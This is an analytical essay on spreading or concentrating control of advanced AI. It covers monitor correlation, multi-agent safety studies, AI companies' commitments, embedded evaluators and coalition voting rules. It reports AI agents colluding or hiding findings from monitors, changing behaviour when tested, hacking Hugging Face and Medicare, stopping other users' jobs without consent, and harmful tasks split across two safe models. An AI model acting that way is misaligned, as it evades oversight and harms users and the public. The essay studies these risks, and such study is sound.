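Using several AI monitors greatly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous plan if they fail independently. If each of three monitors has a 10% chance of missing the plan, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But suppose half of that 10% comes from a flaw they all share, so there is a 5% chance that none of them can recognise the plan. The chance that all three miss it is then just over 5%, about fifty times higher, and adding more monitors with the same flaw will never bring it below 5%.

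Different AI systems probably share flaws, because developers use similar training methods and much of the same data. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and others on text that is designed to defeat one model's safeguards but also works on others. They also note that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which would make them harder for any monitor to catch. There may also be fewer independent systems than there appear to be. A bank, its auditor and its regulator might each use AI from a different vendor, with all three products built on the same underlying model.

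Monitors might also choose not to report what they find. Two misaligned systems with different aims could each do better by sharing power than by leaving humans in charge of both. But neither could be sure that the other would keep the bargain, and developers could reward systems for exposing one another. It isn't clear whether these obstacles would outweigh the incentive to collude among systems much smarter than people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions two incidents in which groups of OpenAI's agents together did serious harm, by hacking the AI company Hugging Face and taking over a German wiki. These incidents show that agents can cooperate in doing damage, but not that agents from rival companies would.

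Even well-behaved systems can miss a harmful task when it is split among them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which attackers completed harmful tasks by combining two individually safe models, neither of which could do the tasks reliably alone.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models to see whether AI that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. In one task, the AI had to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. With the others sent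 home at $500 each, the average would be at least $1,445.

In some runs, a single agent did the task. In others, a manager divided it among eight coders that used the same model as the manager. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about thirty times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

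Greater capability did not always make teams worse. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

The researchers trace much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Team members were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, discover that it would harm patients, and fix it once they knew. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models, and it fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

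Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

The teams in that study shared a goal. Paliskara and colleagues tested agents that each served a different user, which is closer to distributed control. They built 77 scenarios in which users competed for something limited, such as computing time or clinic appointments. In some runs, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. In other runs, one agent served all the users. The table gives the results for two Claude models.

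| Task and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging software changes before a deadline (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

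In the fourth setting, where agents ordered food or booked trips for a group, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did. In all four settings, the separate agents did worse for the group as a whole.

Agents often failed to act on information available to them. In 94–99% of the group orders and bookings that teams completed, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had read the message before acting in only 47–67% of them. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

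GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value. One member overriding the others can therefore benefit the group, though the users whose jobs were stopped might reasonably object.

The problems were often easy to fix. Clearer instructions raised the clinic teams to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent without those instructions. In the computing task, adding an agent to direct the others helped teams of every size. In the group orders, requiring agents to read their messages before paying fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers only ran them again. But the researchers warn that agents from different users may meet in places where nobody has the authority to impose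 a leader or a rule.

### From simulated teams to companies and states

Both studies measure what is lost by dividing control when the alternative is a well-meaning single controller, so they provide little evidence about the main advantage of distributed control, which is protection against a bad controller. The single agent in Paliskara and colleagues' study was trying to serve everyone. An agent that secretly favoured one user could have given that user the whole budget, and nobody else would have had an agent to object.

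Companies and states also have more to lose than these agents did. A state that fears conquest will watch its rival closely, whereas a coding agent loses nothing if another agent's part of the program is faulty. Governments also have intelligence services, institutional memory and standing arrangements for emergencies. The 59-point figure comes from one model on one task, and it would be a mistake to apply it to diplomacy.

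Still, rivals can leave a problem to one another for selfish reasons as well. Suppose one holder makes a bid for dominance and any one of n rivals could stop it. A rival that acts loses c, and each rival loses B if nobody acts, so each would prefer that another did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. It has an equilibrium in which every rival acts with the same probability. Acting and waiting are then equally good for each rival, which means that c = Bq^(n − 1), where q is the chance that a given rival does nothing. The chance that nobody acts is (c/B)^(n/(n − 1)). If c is half of B, a lone rival always acts, but the chance that nobody acts is 25% with two rivals, 42% with five and 48% with twenty.

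The game has other equilibria, in which one rival always acts because everyone knows it will. That rival resembles the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. These equilibria suggest that a balance among many holders would work better if they agreed beforehand who would respond to a violation and who would share the burden. They would also have to trust the chosen holder not to use that role to dominate them.

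### When the holders are balanced but people lose influence

Even if no holder dominated the others, people might still lose their influence over all of them through the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises this fear as people becoming "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The loss can be relative, if people's share of power shrinks, or absolute, if they become less able to get what they need.

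A balance of power could speed up the transfer of decisions to AI. Suppose two states watch each other with AI, and each needs to answer a threat within an hour. Waiting for a cabinet meeting would put a state at a disadvantage, so one state lets AI make more of the decision, and the other follows. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI systems that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, and that this could lead to catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. This could happen even while each holder successfully restrains the others.

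One reply is that people could have a smaller share of power without being worse off. If their share of income fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would have ten times as much as before. Chin and colleagues' account gives this reply some support, though they are not opponents of Kulveit and colleagues. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. For example, a patient can get well without supervising the hospital.

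However, people with 6% of income and no bargaining power would keep that income only as long as the holders let them. Chin and colleagues also count the ability to change one's goals as part of control. If citizens later wanted something that the companies or states opposed, such as slower growth or a different government, their higher income might not help them get it.

Sceptics can also object that people with intent-aligned AI would see the danger coming, and could ask their systems which laws would protect their influence and vote for those laws while their votes still counted. This is a strong objection to the idea that people would gradually lose power without noticing. It is weaker against the argument from competition, because a state that kept people in charge could fall behind one that did not, even if the citizens of both understood what was happening. To avoid that, the holders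 would have to accept the same limits and be able to check whether the others were keeping to them.

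## Whether AI companies can bind themselves and one another

A company can accept some limits without anyone else's agreement. It can promise to test its models, hold back dangerous ones or stop work at some point, and it can let outsiders check that it does. The case for trusting one careful company over many rivals depends partly on whether it would keep such promises once doing so became expensive.

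### The case for a careful leader

A lead gives a company time to look for faults in a new model. A company that is a year ahead can spend six months on this and still release first, while one that is two weeks ahead would fall behind. A careful leader can also guard its weights against thieves, turn away customers who want to do harm, and use its best models to fix security flaws in the world's software before attackers have comparable models. Unlike a new government agency, it already employs people who understand the systems. If someone less careful would take its place, stepping aside would make everyone less safe.

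Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that such a company can also start a race to the top, and that winning customers is only one way to do it. Other companies copy the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to match the practices that attract good staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have told them.

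Amodei is describing his own strategy, and he doesn't say how many practices rivals have adopted. But there is at least one recent example. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised the same for OpenAI, though OpenAI has so far delivered less.

Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence over others, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The size of the lead is also a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI were level in October, so neither had a lead in public models that it could give up to be more cautious. A company with a year's lead in a fast takeoff could be much more cautious, but it would also be close to a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody could make it keep its promises.

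### Cotton-Barratt's One Ring

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt doubts that a careful institution would stay careful. He compares a single dominant AI project to Tolkien's One Ring, which gives its owner the power to control the world and corrupts even those who want to use it well. He thinks something similar could happen even if the AI itself is not evil. People and organisations behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them or refuse to work with them. An organisation that no longer needs anybody escapes those pressures. It also attracts people who want power and will try to take it over.

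The founders' good intentions are less reassuring because power attracts people who would abuse it. Suppose each new chief executive has a 10% chance of being such a person. The chance that at least one of five successors is such a person is then 41%, and one may be enough to cause lasting harm if control is locked in.

Cotton-Barratt also objects to a dominant project even if it behaves well, because everyone else would live at its mercy, like slaves under a kind master. He would worry less about several projects, though they might collude, and less about a large coalition of countries if their citizens had agreed to it. He deliberately presents only one side of the argument, and accepts that a single project might be unavoidable or even the best available option.

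If he is right, an institution becomes harder to hold to its promises as it becomes more powerful. Today's AI companies still need staff, investors, customers and courts, so they should be easier to bind than a company that was far ahead of its rivals.

### OpenAI's board in 2023 and afterwards

OpenAI gave a non-profit board legal control of its business so that investors could not make it put profit first. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving few details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who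 had removed him left the board.

OpenAI's board had a clear right to dismiss Altman. But most of the company's value lay in its people and its access to computing power, and both could go elsewhere.

The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board can enforce safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about safety or the pace of development. A board that could point to a dangerous model might have had more support from the staff.

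AI could strengthen or weaken company boards. If AI systems did most of the work, employees could no longer ruin the company by leaving, so a board could dismiss a chief executive more easily. But a chief executive whom the systems obeyed could ignore the board. The board's power would therefore depend largely on whose instructions the systems followed after a dismissal.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must balance a public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release.

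So the foundation still has roughly the legal power that the board had in 2023. But when the new structure began, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so in a dispute they would mostly be overruling decisions they had made themselves.

### Anthropic's trust, its pause pledge and its flotation

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, created a different safeguard, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust therefore protects the company's mission from ordinary investor pressure, but perhaps not if nearly all investors act together.

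In 2023, the company also promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up with the models' risks. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such a promise made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

Gan's model of three racing labs gives that argument only partial support. In the model, one careful lab reduced risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would, which is disappointing but still worth having. Anthropic could also have foreseen Kaplan's reason in 2023, when it already had competitors. The promise would have been most useful under the conditions in which the company withdrew it. A company with no rivals could not use competition as an excuse, but fewer people would be able to hold it to its word.

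Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion and ending the day valued at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). At that value, a delay to a new model that lowered the share price by 10% would cost shareholders about $175 billion. The directors may accept such a loss for the public's benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders, who would bear the loss, can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

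In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames AI companies' neglect of safety on the race between them and does not single out Anthropic. But he thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

### The statement against Anthropic

The day before Anthropic's flotation, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited the dropped pause pledge. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven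 Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They could agree that Anthropic is unsafe without agreeing on what it should do instead.

Amodei had answered similar criticism in October from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who listed nine actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's stated aims. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Four of the actions concerned growth, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy use of AI to speed up AI research. Two were changes to safety policy, one of which ended the pause pledge. The other three were a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", a draft bill that would override parts of state law, and a letter to Congress attributing Claude's hacking of outsiders to a configuration error rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

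Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. He said Anthropic needed the policy changes for flexibility, and he accepted that it could have handled the last three better. He then listed choices that had cost the company money. They included supporting a Californian AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, blocking many biology requests, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and the dispute with the Department of War. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these choices.

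The list is good evidence that Anthropic's present leaders will give up money for safety, but weaker evidence that anyone could make them or their successors do so. A binding promise must reduce flexibility, because its purpose is to rule out choices that will later look attractive. Calvin's list has the opposite weakness, since a company can buy many chips and still use them carefully. Mowshowitz points out that a company can be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough.

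### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can judge such promises better if they can see how a company works. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because criminals or competitors could use some of it. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine the evidence privately and tell the public what they conclude. The evaluators must not own shares in the company.

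The first team is six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI followed a month later, on 16 November, when it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

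The published terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Team and duration | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information; Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
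| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and selected tests and records | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to study whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that these restrictions might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

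The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for the danger of a hidden lead. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, including those results. If OpenAI had a far more capable model than the public knew about, Transluce could warn the committee but not the public. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

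In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx makes a similar complaint. None of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack, and only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. A cautious start is understandable because the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, but Altman promised employee-level access in September and did not say that standards had to come first.

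*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to the whole approach. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that governments require banks to accept those supervisors and can impose large fines. Without such force, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people working beside them will eventually apply for the better-paid jobs, and may hesitate to offend a future employer.

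Not all of the first moves have been in that direction. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, and Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI. But Karpf is right that these evaluators can only provide information. If METR found that a model was dangerous, it could tell the public but could not stop the company.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review shows that even limited access can reveal a lot. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR did not yet have employee-like access, and the reviewers used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

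Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

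Safety that depends on models' limited abilities will disappear as the models improve. The finding only modestly supports trusting a careful leader, because it leaves open whether Anthropic's care would be enough with much more capable models.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate, but gave readers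 little idea of how close that estimate was to 2.

METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern in a race, but the removal means readers have to trust METR instead of checking its reasoning. Rivalry between companies therefore makes each of them harder to oversee.

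Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Even with more access, evaluators would have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. METR therefore has to rely on judgment, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules.

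### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Companies can also make promises to one another. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, and to help that project instead. The charter leaves the details to later agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

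Such a promise, if kept, would turn a race into a coalition when the danger was greatest. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and likely enough to succeed, and it has a strong interest in deciding that the rival is neither. The promise may also fail to take effect when a race is close. If "success" means getting there first, three equally placed companies can each have at most a one-in-three chance, so none would have to help another. The promise would apply only once a company was clearly ahead, when its rivals' help would matter less.

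No company has yet stopped competing under the charter. Altman's remark to staff in October about not giving ground to competitors suggests that none will soon.

### Amodei's pacing proposal

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without requiring any of them to drop out. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents worked together devotedly in the Hugging Face attack, and he thinks more capable systems that did the same could cause catastrophic damage.

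Amodei proposes three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He says researchers can learn much about the dangers from today's models, but a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for that.

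A pact among the leaders would also have to deal with companies outside it. By Raschka's measure, the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one at the start of December. If the leading companies halved their pace and the others did not slow down, the open model would catch up in six months, since the leaders would make only three months' worth of progress in that time. Six months is much less than the year or two that Amodei wants. Catching up may take longer, because companies that are behind have far fewer chips, and they learn from the leaders' products, so they might slow down too.

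Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but Karpf thinks each part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. He also thinks Anthropic would revise any part that got in its way. A leader does gain when everyone agrees to slow down, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. But the same rule could still protect the public, so Karpf's point is a better reason to have someone else write the rule than to reject it.

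By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself without human control, and some means of pacing the whole field. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

### What a capability limit would measure

An agreement on the pace of AI development requires a way to measure that pace. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested a measure called perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

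AI companies could agree not to let their models' perplexity fall below a certain figure until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower perplexity means better prediction. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If the N words that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If it gave each correct word a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2.

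The measure has the advantage of being a single number that any company can calculate on the same text. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks but no better at predicting text.

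Perplexity is also a poor guide to how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models of the time. By that measure AI passed human ability years ago, so the companies would still have to decide what level of perplexity was dangerous.

Measuring the computing power used in training might be harder to game, but Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's safety law uses that threshold to define a frontier model. A limit based on one measure would probably miss something important, but adding more measures would give companies more to dispute.

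### The White House Accord

The companies have made one set of promises together, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It encourages them to put controls on models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to have their teams and auditors in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

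Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out how weakly these promises are enforced. The text is "morally binding". The auditors report to an independent committee, which is each company's own board, according to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its promises. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of AI development, and Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

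Deadlines make it easier to notice when a company has done nothing. But a company that hires an auditor on time has kept its promise even if the auditor finds serious problems and the board ignores them.

Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how companies report incidents. Görgen doubts that the companies should write those rules. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. It then left the case off a list of incidents it published. Outside researchers at Transluce found intrusions into two US government websites that OpenAI had not noticed. A body that relied on companies' own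 reports would not have learned of those intrusions until OpenAI did.

### When a safety pact is a cartel

Stronger agreements between companies may be illegal. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to compete less, usually by fixing prices or limiting what they sell. American courts condemn such agreements almost automatically, and customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses. Whatever the companies' reasons, a pact to delay better AI would give customers worse products than competition would.

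Companies that agree to limit competition for the sake of safety may still break antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court rejected this argument because competitors are not allowed to decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. Companies can still agree on many safety measures, such as a common test for dangerous biological knowledge, but an agreement to release models more slowly looks much more like the engineers' rule.

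On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, because a company may slow down for its own reasons and several may ask the government for the same rule. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed talks a real pact would need.

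Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both can be right, since companies can share research on safeguards without a waiver but would take a large legal risk by agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). With guidance, companies would know which kinds of cooperation the government does not intend to challenge, but private customers could still sue. An exemption would give more protection, but companies might use it to divide up customers or keep out new rivals while claiming to discuss safety. An exemption would also let a few executives decide together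 how fast everyone else gets access to powerful AI.

Legislation could avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not have to agree with one another on a speed limit set by law. They can still influence what the law requires. Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress that would have let the government block a model only if it proved in court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than the main rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

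## How a coalition of governments would hold control jointly

A law that slows American AI companies does not bind Chinese ones, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. Governments could address this together by building powerful AI in one shared project, or by keeping separate projects and agreeing on limits for all of them. In both cases, a member would need the others' approval for certain steps, and how many must approve matters a lot.

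### How many members should have to agree

Suppose a coalition has five members, and each independently has a 10% chance of turning bad, meaning that it would use powerful AI to seize power if it could. If any member can act alone, the chance that at least one turns bad is 41%, about four times the risk from a single controller with the same 10% chance. If three members must agree, at least three have to turn bad, and the chance of that is 0.9%.

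Requiring more members to agree makes deadlock more likely. Suppose each of five members independently has a 30% chance of wrongly opposing a step that the coalition needs to take, such as releasing a model that would help fight a new disease. Requiring three members to agree would block the step 16% of the time, while requiring all five would block it 83% of the time.

| Rule | Danger if members turn bad independently | Danger with a 2% chance that all turn bad together | Chance that a needed step fails |
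|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of five can act | 41% | 36% | 0.2% |
| Two of five must agree | 8.1% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 2.5% | 16% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.05% | 2.0% | 47% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 2.0% | 83% |

On these figures, a three-of-five vote is better than one controller in both respects, because a lone controller would wrongly hold back 30% of the time. But a vote takes longer than a decision by one controller, which could matter in a fast takeoff.

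The low figures also depend on members turning bad independently. In the third column, each member's total chance of turning bad is still 10%, but that includes a 2% chance that something turns all five at once. The shared risk nearly triples the danger under the three-of-five rule, and no stricter rule can bring the danger below 2%. If the members always turned bad together, the danger would be 10% under every rule, the same as with one controller.

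The coalition's members could all stop serving its purpose at once. They might all use AI from a supplier that had given it a secret loyalty, or the strongest member might pressure the rest. They might also do it by choice. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argues that governments able to carry out a plan that protects everyone could instead agree on a version that protects only them.

If members deadlock, a new training run is blocked when it needs their approval but goes ahead when they have to vote to stop it. A three-of-five vote to stop a dangerous run fails 16% of the time. A coalition worried about runaway AI would therefore want to require approval before training. Approval before release would be too late if one member's staff could already use the model internally. Changes to what the AI is told to value also need prior approval, since one member could otherwise make the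 AI loyal to that member and ignore later votes.

### What the Baruch Plan and Intelsat show

Governments have tried to share control of powerful technologies before. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have owned or managed the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. A country with a lead wants to keep it until the controls work, which gives its rival a reason to reject them.

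Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, was more successful. The United States could have built the system alone, but in 1964 it set up a joint organisation with Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Americans began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% on top of the American vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them.

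The satellites covered every continent by 1969. The first agreement was temporary, and the one that replaced it in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. So a leading country can accept limits, and even a planned loss of influence, when it gains something by sharing. But no member could use the satellites to dominate the others, and the United States gave up less by limiting its vote than it would by giving up control of superintelligence.

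### Who has the deciding vote

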